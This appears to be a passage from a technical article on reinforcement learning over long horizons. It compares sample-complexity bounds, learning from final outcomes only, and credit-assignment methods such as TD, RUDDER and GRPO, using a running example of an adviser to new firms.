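| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | S⁵A⁴(log H)³/ε³ | 1 × 10¹² | 1.3 × 10¹³ |
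| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 (MVP) | (SA/ε² + S²A/ε) log H | 25,000 | 59,000 |
| Li and colleagues, 2021 | (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ | about 10²² if the exponent is S | the same |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | S⁹A³/ε² | 1.25 × 10¹³ | the same |
| Li and Yang, 2023 | S²A/ε² + S⁹A³/ε | 1.25 × 10¹² | the same |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε | 5,000 + 1.25 × 10¹¹ | the same |

The proof guarantees that the 125 billion firms in the last row are enough, but nobody has measured how many are needed. The large powers of S and A come from the proof's method of exploration, and Zhou and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm or analysis could remove the second term. If someone instead proved that part of it is unavoidable, that would show that problems with many decisions need more episodes than one-decision problems when data are limited. At present, the main term is larger than the second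 only if ε is below 1/(S⁷A²), which is 4 billionths in the firm example.

For the adviser, the bound with log H is by far the smallest of the guarantees, and only an extremely long episode would change that. The MVP formula reaches 125 billion firms only when log H is about 12.5 million, which means the number of decisions has more than five million digits. Zhang and colleagues motivate their 2022 result with similar extremes, such as H = 2^K, where K is the number of episodes. With 100 episodes, each would contain about 10³⁰ decisions. In such cases, log H grows as fast as the number of episodes, so the older guarantee becomes useless.

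The formal version of the 2026 theorem requires at least 200 states and 8 actions, so it does not cover the firm example. It also applies only to very long episodes, because its conditions on how the algorithm divides up an episode imply that H is at least about 35,000 × S³(log S)², or roughly 8 trillion decisions for 200 states. For much shorter episodes, log H is no larger than the other logarithms that the formulas omit, and MVP already gives the same main term. Removing log H completes the theory but makes no practical difference to an adviser who makes one decision a day.

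MVP's 25,000 is not a forecast either. One part of its bonus is about 51 times the usual standard error, before multiplying by a further factor for the permitted chance of failure. If the future values vary as much as the scale allows and the chance of failure is 5%, this part alone exceeds 1, the highest possible total reward, until the learner has tried an action about 2,400 times in the same state. Until then, the learner treats the action as if it might earn that maximum. In practice, a developer would use a smaller bonus and give up the guarantee.

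These are all worst-case bounds. For easier problems, where the best action is clearly better than the rest, other bounds depend on the size of that gap. Zhang and colleagues (2022) note that problems with many decisions do differ from one-decision problems by this measure.

### What the results assume

The cancellation of H depends on the process repeating itself. If it differs at every step, each combination of state, action and step has only N/(SA) observations instead of NH/(SA), and the rough calculation gives an error of

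H × 1/(2√H) × √(SA/N) = ½√(SAH/N).

Reducing this to ε takes SAH/(4ε²) episodes, a number that again grows with H. Zhang and colleagues make the same point in terms of regret, which gains an unavoidable factor of √H when the process changes from step to step. That factor corresponds to a factor of H in the number of episodes.

H need not return in full, though, because the number of firms needed depends on how many different ways the process can behave, which need not increase with the number of decisions. Suppose a toy shop's customers behave differently in each of four seasons but consistently within a season, and the developer knows when each season begins. There are then four sets of transition probabilities to learn. By the rough calculation, the number of firms grows about fourfold, from 5,000 to 20,000, whether the adviser makes decisions monthly or daily.

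The learner must also observe every part of the state that affects what happens next. Suppose the owner's ability affects a firm all year but is not captured by the 10 states. The firm's 365 daily transitions then share a hidden cause, so they may reveal a lot about that owner but are not 365 independent observations of how firms in general respond to advice. Making decisions more often cannot make up for having observed few owners. Adding the firm's history to the state would replace this problem with an enormous S.

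Each episode must also be a fresh, independent start of the same process. New firms in one town may not meet this condition. If the adviser tells ten bakeries to expand, the result for each depends on what the other nine do. A recession can make all of that year's estimates wrong in the same direction, and averaging over more firms from the same year will not correct the error.

The assumption about rewards causes a less obvious problem. The 2022 and 2026 papers assume that the reward for each action in each state is known, on the grounds that the transitions are the hard part to learn. The 2020 and 2021 algorithms of Wang, Li and Zhang learn the rewards, but they observe one at every step. All five papers also assume that the rules for rewards stay the same throughout the episode. A score that arrives only at the end of the year does not fit this assumption, because being in a good state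 earns nothing in June and may earn a full point in December.

The limit on the total reward does not solve this. Li and colleagues prove that if an agent can take the same action in the same state more than once in an episode, the reward for it can be at most 2S/H. Otherwise, the agent could repeat a loop and collect more than 1 in total. With 10 states (S) and 365 decisions (H), the limit is about 0.055. Only something that can happen just once, such as opening the combination lock, can earn a single reward of 1. A firm can pass through the same business conditions many times, so the smaller limit applies to any action it can repeat in them.

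The argument about falling values also fails when the only reward is a final score. A thriving firm may be worth more to the adviser with one month left than with eleven, because it has less time to get into trouble. An algorithm that spends the end of each episode exploring could also ruin that score. Adding the date to the state would restore the assumption but multiply the number of states by H.

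However, the transitions still repeat. If the learner sees the firm's state throughout the year and the final score depends only on the last state and action, the learner has only 50 more averages to learn. The rough calculation then suggests that the number of firms needed is of the same order as before, although the theorems as stated do not guarantee this.

### When there are too many states to list

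None of these bounds helps if the learner cannot list the states. *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) extended the results to processes described exactly by a linear formula in d known features.

The earlier methods estimate the transition probabilities and calculate the values from them, which is impossible here because the unknown part of the model grows with the number of states. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the values directly by regression. Because the values differ from step to step, the learner has to solve H regression problems with the same data. The proof works because it bounds the total change in the values over an episode by a power of d, whatever the horizon.

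Their regret after K episodes is at most about d^5.5 √K + d^6.5, omitting logarithmic factors that include powers of log H. The usual conversion turns the first term into d¹¹/ε² episodes, which is 10 trillion with 10 features and ε = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues cite a regret bound of d√(HK) for processes that may change at every step, with each reward at most 1/H. This corresponds to d²H/ε² episodes, or 120,000 for 12 decisions per episode and the same d and ε. The two bounds rest on different assumptions about rewards, but on these formulas, with 10 features, the horizon-free bound is smaller only above a billion decisions per episode. The horizon-free algorithm is also computationally inefficient because it must search through every model consistent with the data.

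A more favourable case is the *linear mixture* process, an unknown weighted combination of d known processes. For example, a developer might have ten simulators of how firms behave and believe that real firms behave like some blend of them. The learner has only ten weights to estimate. Zhang and colleagues report that Zhou and Gu found an efficient algorithm for this case in 2022, with regret close to the best possible and almost no dependence on H. The guarantee assumes that some blend of the simulators matches reality exactly.

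Neither extension removes the need for a process that repeats at every step.

### More decisions in the same year

These bounds count episodes, which is their most important feature for training on results that take a year. If the process repeats and the states are few and visible, a developer can divide the year into more decisions with relatively few additional firms. Under the MVP formula, moving from monthly to daily advice raises the number of firms needed from 25,000 to 59,000. The total number of decisions rises from about 300,000 to more than 21 million, but these take a computer little work.

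Even with these bounds, a firm that receives daily advice still takes a year to complete one episode. The lower bound of 5,000 firms is the same as for an adviser that makes a single recommendation at the start of the year. The additional decisions help only by revealing transitions, so the learner has to observe each firm's state throughout the year as well as its final score.

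## Learning when only the final result is seen

The adviser to new firms sees each firm's state every month but gets only one score, at the end of the year. If a firm scores 0.7, the adviser can't tell whether hiring in March helped or did harm that a cost cut in August made up for. Monthly scores would give the adviser twelve pieces of evidence from each firm about which decisions worked. With a single score, it has to work out the value of each decision by comparing firms.

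The difficulty of learning from only the final result depends largely on how the decisions combine to produce it. Annual profit is the sum of monthly profits, so a good decision in June increases it regardless of what happens in other months. A rocket reaches orbit only if every stage works, so a good decision about one stage makes no difference when another stage fails.

Early theoretical work on this problem mostly assumed few states or a linear formula for the reward. Examples include *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* by Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2021) and *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* by Chatterji and colleagues (2021). Later work allows many more states and less regular rewards.

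### Fitting monthly contributions to yearly totals

Suppose a firm's score is the sum of twelve monthly contributions, and only the total is recorded. Two firms have identical years except that one hires in June and the other cuts costs. The first scores 0.62 and the second 0.57, so hiring in June appears to be worth 0.05 more than cutting costs, though luck could have made the gap larger or smaller.

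Real firms rarely match so neatly, but a regression can make all the comparisons at once. The learner looks for a reward function r, which assigns a contribution to each action in each state. It chooses the r that minimises the sum, over all recorded episodes, of

[r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − Y]²,

where Y is the episode's score. If every month works the same way, the adviser has 50 unknown contributions, one for each combination of 10 states and 5 actions. A firm that hires for five months in one state and cuts costs for seven months in another supplies the equation 5x + 7y = Y, plus noise. Monthly scores would supply twelve equations with one unknown each.

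If contributions differ by month, some of them remain unknown no matter how many firms the adviser sees. For example, adding 0.02 to every March contribution and subtracting 0.02 from every April contribution doesn't change any firm's total. This error is harmless because it doesn't change any policy's total either.

An error is more dangerous if it cancels out in the recorded firms but not under a new policy. Suppose every recorded firm that hired in March also cut costs in April. The regression could give hiring 0.1 too much credit and cost-cutting 0.1 too little. A new policy that hires in March and makes no changes in April would look 0.1 better than it is.

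Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that such errors stay bounded if the process is Markov and the policy that produced the records looked only at the current state. Suppose many firms reach the same state at the end of March. What happens next does not depend on how they got there, so the records contain many combinations of beginnings and endings. If the fitted contributions were too high for some beginnings but not for others, some fitted totals would not match the records. A good fit to the totals therefore requires nearly equal errors for all the common beginnings and offsetting errors for the common endings. The same cancellation occurs for a new policy that passes through the same states.

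Human consultants may not meet the condition. A consultant who always makes cuts in April after hiring in March, whatever state the firm is in by then, would produce the misleading records described above.

The guarantee also depends on *coverage*, or how well the records include the situations the new policy would meet and the actions it would take. Jia and colleagues measure coverage with a factor, C. For each step, state and action, they divide how often the new policy would take that action in that state by how often the recorded policy did, and C is the largest of these ratios. If the recorded firms received random advice, each of the five actions came up a fifth of the time, so C is about 5, provided the new policy does not change which states firms reach.

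The same ratio for whole episodes is far larger, since a particular sequence of twelve recommendations comes up in only one random year in 244 million. Researchers had thought outcome-only feedback very hard because it seemed to require coverage of whole episodes. The bound from Jia and colleagues needs only the step-by-step factor. For totals between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most about

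H^(3/2) × √(C log|R| / n),

where n is the number of episodes and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. The error falls to ε when n reaches H³C log|R|/ε². For twelve decisions and ε = 0.1, H³/ε² alone is 172,800.

The learner could use half of its episodes to fit the contributions and then fill in the missing monthly rewards for the other half. It could give these completed records to any algorithm that expects a reward at every step. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes is "no more statistically difficult" than learning from step rewards, "up to polynomial factors in horizon". Those factors matter a great deal when each episode takes a year, since they can include H³, which is 1,728 for twelve decisions.

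### The cost of a single score

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how large that factor has to be when the learner has a fixed set of records. Their algorithm fits rewards and values together and rates each policy pessimistically, so that it does not choose a policy merely because the records contain little evidence against it. With step rewards between 0 and 1, and so a total between 0 and H, it needs about H⁴C/ε² episodes. They also prove that no algorithm can beat the H⁴/ε² growth rate.

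Dividing the bound by H² converts it to the normalised scale, giving H²C/ε². At ε = 0.1, this is 14,400 × C episodes for twelve decisions and about 270,000 × C for 52 decisions. If C is 5, as with random advice, the adviser would need 72,000 firms for monthly decisions.

The lower bound comes from a simple problem with one state and two possible actions at each step, so the actions don't affect the next state. The final result is a success or a failure, and choosing the better action at any step raises the chance of success by the same small amount.

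A rough calculation for a firm shows where H² comes from. If choosing wrongly in all twelve months lowers the chance of success by 0.1, each wrong choice lowers it by 0.1/12, or about 0.8 percentage points. To learn the right choice for June, the adviser compares the success rates of firms that took each action in June. With n firms divided equally between the two actions, the standard error of the difference is about 1/√n, because each result reflects chance events from the whole year. The standard error falls to 0.1/12 when n is (12/0.1)², or 14,400. The same firms can be used for all twelve comparisons, so learning every month's choice does not add another factor of H.

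If the adviser instead saw a separate success or failure each month, worth 1/12 of a point, the difference it had to detect would be the same, but the noise would be only a twelfth as large, and 100 firms would be enough. Ren and Xie compare their result with a lower bound for step rewards that also covers harder problems than this one. After normalisation, that bound is H/ε², or 1,200 episodes for twelve decisions. By this comparison, seeing only a single score increases the number of episodes needed by a factor of H.

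The number of firms needed also depends on how noisy the final score is. If the score were the average of twelve independent monthly successes and failures, its variance would be a twelfth of that of a single yes-or-no result, and the rough calculation would give 1,200 firms instead of 14,400. Recording a firm's profit for the year is therefore better than recording only whether it made one, unless profits are so erratic that the extra detail is mostly luck.

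These figures are growth rates that leave out constants. The constant in the lower bound is about one millionth, and the proof covers only values of ε below about 1/8,000 of the possible range, so it does not establish that the adviser needs 14,400 firms. The upper bound also omits the logarithm of the number of candidate reward and value functions, which can be large when the adviser must estimate up to 600 monthly contributions. Even the simple problem used to prove the lower bound has up to 2^H candidate reward functions, so the logarithm can grow in proportion to H. The two bounds are therefore further apart than the formulas show.

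### Exploring with one score per episode

An adviser that can choose what to try next does not have to depend on what old records cover. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends optimism, the usual exploration method, to a learner that sees only final scores.

In each round, the algorithm searches over pairs of a reward function and a value function, which predicts the future reward from each action in each state. It picks the pair with the highest predicted total reward, after subtracting penalties for rewards that fit the observed scores badly and for values that don't agree with the rewards and the observed transitions. It then tries the policy that looks best under that pair. If the policy scores lower than predicted, those scores count against the pair in later rounds.

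Each round uses H episodes. In the first, the learner follows the new policy for one step and then switches to a fixed routine, such as never intervening. In the second, it switches after two steps, and so on. Comparing firms that switch after April with firms that switch after March helps isolate the new policy's effect in April.

Chen and colleagues show that fitting the rewards first and exploring afterwards can fail. Many reward functions may fit the scores seen so far, and the regression could select one that makes an untried part of the problem look worthless. The learner would then never go there and never collect the scores that could correct the error. In the worst case, no number of episodes is enough. Choosing rewards and values together avoids this problem because the learner assumes an untried action is good until the scores show otherwise.

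For normalised rewards, the algorithm needs about

C_cov × d × H³/ε²

episodes. Here d measures the complexity of the reward and value functions and is roughly the number of adjustable parameters at each step. C_cov is the *coverability* of the problem. To calculate it, imagine choosing the best possible mix of data for each step, one that includes every situation and action that any policy might meet. C_cov is the largest factor by which some policy could still visit a situation and action more often than the mix does. Coverability is a property of the problem and not of any particular set of records, and the learner doesn't need to know the ideal mix.

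With 10 states and 5 actions, C_cov is at most 50, because a mix can give each of the 50 combinations an equal share. If d is also about 50, the formula gives 432 million firms for monthly decisions. The method is meant for problems with too many states to list, so it is a poor choice for a problem with ten. It is mainly valuable for the comparison with step rewards. Chen and colleagues report that their bound is only about H times the bound for a similar algorithm that sees every reward.

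The learner may not need a numerical score. Chen and colleagues extend their results to a learner that is told only which of two episodes went better, and so do Ren and Xie. The amount of data needed still grows with H at the same rate if the chance that the better episode wins follows a standard formula, though the constants can be much larger.

### A two-step problem that becomes exponentially harder

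That guarantee depends on low coverability. Chen and colleagues construct a problem with only two steps and known transitions, in which the rewards depend on d unknown numbers. A learner that sees the reward at each step needs about d²/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of the best, but one that sees only the total needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially in d, even to get within 0.1.

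A simplified example shows how adding two rewards can hide so much. Suppose an action is a direction in a space with d dimensions, and z measures how closely it points towards a hidden target, minus a threshold. The first reward is z and the second is max(0, −z), ignoring constants that keep the rewards positive. The first reward changes with every change of direction, so it soon leads the learner to the target. But the total is

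z + max(0, −z) = max(0, z),

which is zero for every direction that falls short of the threshold. When d is large, nearly all directions do. The learner then sees the same total almost every time and has no clue about which way to turn.

This does not contradict the upper bound, because C_cov is itself exponentially large when no single mix of data can cover so many directions well. An adviser with five actions and ten states cannot face this problem, but one that chooses among millions of business plans might if it used a formula to generalize from one plan to another.

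### When every stage must succeed

Ren and Xie also study projects that yield a reward only if every stage succeeds. The hard case is the combination lock from earlier, with two possible actions at each stage. Here, though, the learner cannot see how far it has got, and it has only the records of projects whose managers chose actions at random.

If a project has H stages and actions are chosen at random, one project in 2^H succeeds on average, and each failure rules out only the exact sequence of actions that produced it. Ren and Xie prove that with 2^(H−2) or fewer recorded episodes (1,024 for 12 stages), every method has an expected shortfall of at least 1/8 in the worst case. The number of episodes must therefore grow in proportion to 2^H.

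The coverage factor in this problem is only 2, since the right action at each stage appears in half of the records. The problem is hard because the stage results are multiplied instead of added. If they were added, the right choice at one stage would raise the score whatever happened at the others. When 12 stages are multiplied, it raises the score only if the other 11 choices are also right, which happens in one random project in 2,048.

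Other ways of combining results can lose just as much information. Suppose the score records only a firm's best month and every firm does best in December. The score then contains no information about the other eleven months, so a learner cannot find out how to improve them, however many firms it observes.

### How the claims fit together

Jia and colleagues' statement that outcomes are nearly as good as step rewards applies to scores that are sums. Ren and Xie agree that the sample complexity is polynomial in H for such scores, and their exponential result concerns scores that are products. The table gives the bounds on the normalised scale with ε = 0.1, again omitting constants and logarithms other than log|R|.

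| Feedback | Growth in episodes | 12 decisions | 52 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score at every step (lower bound) | H/ε² | 1,200 | 5,200 |
| One total, fixed records (Ren and Xie) | H²C/ε² | 14,400 × C | 270,400 × C |
| One total, fixed records (Jia and colleagues) | H³C log\|R\|/ε² | 172,800 × C log\|R\| | 14 million × C log\|R\| |
| One total, learner explores (Chen and colleagues) | C_cov d H³/ε² | 172,800 × C_cov d | 14 million × C_cov d |
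| One result that requires every stage to succeed | 2^H | 4,096 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |

For 12 stages, the exponential figure is lower than the others for a single score because the all-success problem has no noise. For 52 stages, it is about 17 billion times Ren and Xie's figure for a sum, not counting the factor of C in theirs.

The two results for fixed records differ by a factor of H, partly because Jia and colleagues assume a limit only on the total reward. After normalisation, Ren and Xie's bound also requires each month's contribution to be at most 1/H, so it covers a score that builds up gradually over the year but not one that depends entirely on December. Ren and Xie also use a sharper inequality to transfer the fit from the recorded policy to a new one.

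Both results also depend on a useful description of the firm's state. If the adviser treats a firm's entire history as its state, covering the final states means covering whole episodes, and C rises from about 5 to as much as 244 million. Jia and colleagues point out that this happens when a language model's state is all the text so far, as is usual in theoretical analyses. Their favourable result therefore doesn't automatically apply to an adviser that reads and remembers everything.

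The horizon-free bounds do not remove these sample requirements because they do not apply to learning from a single final score. None of the three papers on outcome-only feedback gives a bound without H.

### What real projects reveal

Few real projects are as hard as the all-success example. People usually choose better than at random, so more of their projects succeed, and they often find out where a failed project went wrong. Some projects do come close, such as a twelve-step synthesis in which the chemist tests only the final product, or a series of grant applications rejected without comments.

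Suppose each stage of a project normally succeeds 90% of the time, and a better method raises the rate at one stage to 95%. With 12 stages, about 28% of projects normally succeed, and the better method adds 1.6 percentage points. If half the projects use each method, it takes about 3,300 projects for the standard error to shrink to the size of that difference. With 52 stages, 0.4% of projects normally succeed, and it takes about 309,000. The number of projects needed still grows exponentially with the number of stages, but by about 11% per stage instead of 100%.

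If the developer can see the result of the stage in question, the other stages no longer add noise. The difference to detect is then 5 percentage points, and 144 projects that reach that stage are enough by the same standard.

Seeing the result of each stage also solves Ren and Xie's hard case, though how much it helps depends on whether grading continues after a failure. If every stage is graded, a single project reveals the right action at all 12, because a failure at any stage means the other action was right. If the project stops at the first failure, only one in 2,048 random records contains a result for the last stage. A learner that chooses its own actions can still reach that stage quickly, as it can with a lock that shows its progress.

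A firm's survival is formally an all-success result, since the firm has to survive all twelve months. But if half of new firms last the year, the average monthly survival rate is about 94%, so successes are common. The month a firm closes is also usually known, which gives the adviser a result for every month until then. An adviser scored on survival would therefore face a much easier problem than the worst case, as long as its developer kept the closing dates and not just whether each firm survived the year.

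## How training algorithms pass a late reward back to earlier actions

The bounds so far describe what a well-designed learner could achieve, but many of the algorithms behind them exist mainly to prove theorems. Developers use simpler rules, which differ in how they divide a late reward among the actions that came before it. Researchers call the problem of how to divide it *credit assignment*.

### Three updates on one chain

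Suppose the adviser wants to estimate the *value* of a firm's state each month, meaning the average final score of firms in that state under the current policy. A *Monte Carlo* method waits for the final score, G, and moves every estimate towards it:

V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + α[G − V(s_t)].

The *learning rate*, α, is the fraction of the gap that each update closes.

*Policy gradient* methods also use the whole result, but they change the probabilities of actions directly. If a firm scores 0.7 and the average is 0.6, the method makes all twelve recommendations more likely, in proportion to the difference of 0.1. A harmful cost cut in August gets the same credit as a good hire in March. These errors average out over many firms, because harmful actions turn up more often in firms that score badly.

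The correction takes a long time when luck has a large effect. Suppose luck shifts a firm's expected score by about 0.05 in a typical month. Over twelve months the variances add up to 0.03, for a standard deviation of 0.17. If hiring in January is worth 0.02 more than cutting costs and half the firms do each, the adviser needs 300 firms to bring the standard error down to 0.02. For a December decision, 25 firms are enough if the adviser compares firms that entered December in the same state, because only one month of luck remains. A policy gradient that compares every firm with the same overall average needs 300 firms for December too.

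*Temporal-difference* (TD) learning avoids most of this noise by using the next month's estimate as its target:

V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + α[V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)].

Only December's estimate is updated directly from the score, so the score affects earlier months' estimates slowly. Suppose every firm passes through the same twelve states and scores 1, all estimates start at 0, and α is 0.1. The first firm raises December's estimate to 0.1 and changes nothing else. The second raises December's to 0.19 and November's to 0.01. January's estimate doesn't change until the twelfth firm, which raises it by one trillionth. It reaches 0.5 after 117 firms and 0.9 after about 160.

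Multi-step methods are a compromise between updating from the next step's estimate and waiting for the final outcome. With monthly steps, a four-step update uses the estimate from four months later, so information about the late reward moves back four months at a time.

| Update | Months of luck in each target | Firms until January's estimate is halfway |
|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | 1 | 117 |
| Four-step TD | 4 | 27 |
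| Monte Carlo | up to 12 | 7 |

Another mixture, TD(λ), passes the score to all earlier states at once but multiplies it by λ for each step back. With λ = 0.9 and one decision a month, January receives 31% as much as December. With 365 daily decisions, the first day receives almost nothing.

The learning rate matters at least as much as the number of steps. If α is 1/i at the i-th update, each estimate becomes the average of all its past targets, including the zeros from before the score reached it. January's estimate then takes about 65,000 firms to get halfway, and each additional month multiplies that number by about 2.7. A constant rate avoids this slowdown but never fully averages out the noise. At α = 0.1, an estimate is only about as precise as the average of 19 results.

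These figures count updates, and an update doesn't require data from a new firm. A developer can apply the TD rule to the same records repeatedly until the late reward affects the scores for January. This takes only computing time, but it doesn't remove the effect of chance on the recorded results.

### RUDDER

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) gave an early and detailed account of how late reward causes bias and variance. TD estimates are biased while they still depend on their starting values, and the paper argues that the number of updates needed to correct this bias grows exponentially with the delay. Monte Carlo estimates don't have this bias, but chance events late in an episode add variance to the estimate for every earlier state that can lead to them. The number of affected states can also grow exponentially with the delay.

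The theorem on TD gives the size of the first update, which is α raised to the number of steps, but not how long learning takes. In the chain above, the first update was a trillionth, yet the estimate got halfway after 117 firms. Arjona-Medina and colleagues make their claim about episodes that follow random paths, and they treat a fixed sequence of states as an easier exception.

One remedy is to replace the late reward with immediate rewards that add up to the same total. For a pass/fail result, the ideal immediate reward is the change in the chance of success. Suppose a firm starts the year with a 50% chance of survival, which rises to 58% after it hires in March and falls to 52% after it cuts costs in August. The reward is 0.08 for the hire and −0.06 for the cut. If the firm survives, the initial 0.5 and a final correction of 0.48 bring the total to 1. With these rewards, no action changes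 the expected total of later rewards, so the learner can compare actions in a state by averaging their immediate rewards.

RUDDER trains a neural network to predict the final return at each step, based on what has happened so far. Each step's reward is the difference between two consecutive predictions. A correction at the end keeps the total equal to the real return, so the best policy stays the same even when the predictions are wrong. But poor predictions leave more of the reward until the end, which slows learning.

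The researchers measured how many episodes each method took to reach 90% of the best possible return. One task had 20 moves, of which only the first two mattered. The right pair lost 50 points immediately and earned 150 at the end, while any other pair earned 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER needed significantly fewer episodes than every method compared with it on this task and on two others, across 100 trials for each length of delay. The researchers had designed each task to expose a weakness of a rival method, so the results show that these weaknesses exist but not how common they are.

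The team also tested RUDDER on 52 Atari games, adding it to a standard policy-gradient method and training on 200 million frames per game. It learned faster than the standard method alone on 32 games and had the higher final score on 29. Fifty-two coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 29 to 23 about half the time. RUDDER did considerably better on four games the researchers selected for their delayed rewards. They acknowledge that the network has trouble with very long sequences and that redistribution can create spurious rewards.

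Later theory supports the idea under certain conditions. RUDDER's network, much like the regression that Jia and colleagues analysed, has to learn from one score per episode, so it is most likely to work where their conditions hold. When a project succeeds only if every stage does, and almost no recorded project has succeeded, a predictor has very little to learn from.

### When temporal differences reduce noise

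*On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) analyses an advantage of TD that RUDDER's criticism leaves out. Suppose ten firms hire in January, after which five are in a strong state and five in a weak one. Monte Carlo estimates the value of hiring from those ten firms' final scores alone. TD uses the estimated values of the two states, which also draw on firms that reached them without hiring. If 100 firms have passed through each state, the monthly luck assumed earlier gives a standard error of about 0.055 for Monte Carlo and 0.020 for TD. Monte Carlo would need nearly eight times as many hires to match TD's standard error.

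Pan and Schölkopf prove that the variance of TD is eventually no greater than that of Monte Carlo, however many steps each update covers. For a fixed number of observations, a series of short updates has no more variance than a single long one. The proof assumes a fixed policy, a finite list of states and, in its main version, fresh samples from every state in each phase, which a developer can't get from real firms. The advantage over Monte Carlo also disappears when all the sampled paths lead to the same next state, because there are no separate estimates to average.

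If an adviser treats a firm's whole history as its state, hardly any two firms will share a state. Temporal-difference (TD) learning then has few other records to draw on unless the network correctly identifies which histories are alike.

TD's advantage over Monte Carlo methods is less clear with deep networks. In *TD or not TD*, Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2018) trained agents to find health kits in a three-dimensional maze and delayed the reward by 2 to 32 steps. A Monte Carlo method that counted rewards only a limited number of steps ahead did no worse than TD, even with these delays. Results varied on standard games. The Monte Carlo method scored 35.9 against 32.4 for a 20-step TD method in a combat game, but −4.2 against 8.9 in Pong. Limiting the number of steps keeps chance events in the distant future out of the training target. It doesn't help an adviser whose only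 reward comes after a year, because any shorter limit would exclude the reward.

### One score for thousands of tokens

A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes a typical training set-up for multi-step tasks, in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same task and each attempt receives a single score of 0 or 1. The usual method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, every token in the successes gets a credit of about +1.73 and every token in the failures gets about −0.58.

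This works for short attempts, but attempts have become much longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, reports about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens for mathematics problems. Tasks that involve tools or websites often take 100,000 to 500,000 tokens over 10 to 100 or more turns. When such an attempt fails, one wrong command on the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of sensible later ones.

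GRPO also relies on being able to restart a task, because it compares several attempts at the same one. A developer can give a model the same programming problem eight times, but can't restart a bakery under the same conditions. The bakery's results would have to be compared with those of other firms, and the differences between firms would add further noise.

### At most one bit

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord argues that training frontier models with reinforcement learning provides very little information for the computing it uses. Before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict the next token in existing text. Because there are so many possible tokens, each one can provide up to 16 bits of information, though Ord estimates that it provides about 3 bits for most of this training. A pass/fail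 result provides at most 1 bit, however long the attempt. A hard mathematics problem can take more than 10,000 tokens to produce that bit. For a task that takes a person an hour or more, Ord guesses 1 bit per million tokens.

If the chance of success is p, the average information in a result is at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This quantity, the *entropy*, is greatest when success and failure are equally likely. A rare success is very informative, at 6.6 bits when p is 1%, but the 99 failures that accompany it on average carry almost nothing. GRPO has the same difficulty in a more direct form, since a group whose attempts all get the same score gives no credit to anything.

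| Success rate | Maximum bits per result | Groups of 8 with identical scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 92% |

Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar argument in terms of bits per sample. He concludes that training should keep the success rate well above 1%, for example by making tasks harder only as the model improves.

A real outcome usually provides far less than one bit of useful information, because much of the uncertainty that entropy measures is due to luck. Suppose a firm survives with probability 0.5 under one policy and 0.6 under another, and the developer has no idea which policy is which. Observing whether the firm survives provides almost one bit of information, but only 0.007 bits concern which policy it followed. At that rate, it takes about 137 firms to get one bit of useful information, close to the 100 that 1/ε² gives for a difference of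 ε = 0.1.

Ord quotes Steve Newman's complaint that a model trained on month-long projects would learn slowly, at one bit a month. That rate applies to a single project, but a developer who can run 10,000 at once may get up to 10,000 bits a month.

The limit also applies only to information from the score. Patel observes that an entrepreneur learns little from the fact that her last company failed and much more from what she saw while running it. The horizon-free algorithms similarly learn transition probabilities from every month of a firm's year. Policy-gradient training uses the observed transitions much less, because they affect the update only through the model's actions and the final score.

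### Why so few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning has greatly improved language models despite these limits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, attributes this to how useful each bit of information in the reward is. Most of the information in ordinary text is irrelevant to a given task, while a pass/fail score directly measures success at it. The essay reports that strong gains can appear after as few as ten training steps, each of which uses many attempts. It also notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well, even though imitation provides a signal on every token.

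Ord anticipates part of this reply. He notes that information about success is almost always relevant, while much of the text on the internet has little value, and suggests that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow skill. The essay also accepts that reinforcement learning provides few bits of information. According to the essay, the method works when the starting model is already close to the desired behaviour, and it could not teach a model language from scratch.

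Small amounts of information also add up. *sft v rl* (2025) cites an estimate that 32 attempts at each of 10,000 mathematics problems provide at most 320,000 bits. Picking out one of the adviser's 5¹²⁰ policies takes only 279 bits, but the adviser gets those bits slowly because its results are noisy.

### Credit for individual steps

A third reply is that training need not depend on the final score alone. Seeing whether a stage succeeded gives the learner new information, but many recent methods only divide the final score among smaller steps, which can make better use of the existing evidence without adding to it. Zhang counts 56 credit assignment methods for language models published between January 2024 and July 2026.

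Estimates of the credit for a single step are noisy because later events also affect the result. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the credit for the whole attempt and adjusts it by an estimate for each step. It keeps more of the adjustment when the action itself explains more of the variation in results. If the action accounts for a variance of 0.01 and later events for 0.03, the method keeps about a quarter of the adjustment. The researchers trained three language models on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments, and report consistent improvements over the methods they compared it with, without additional attempts.

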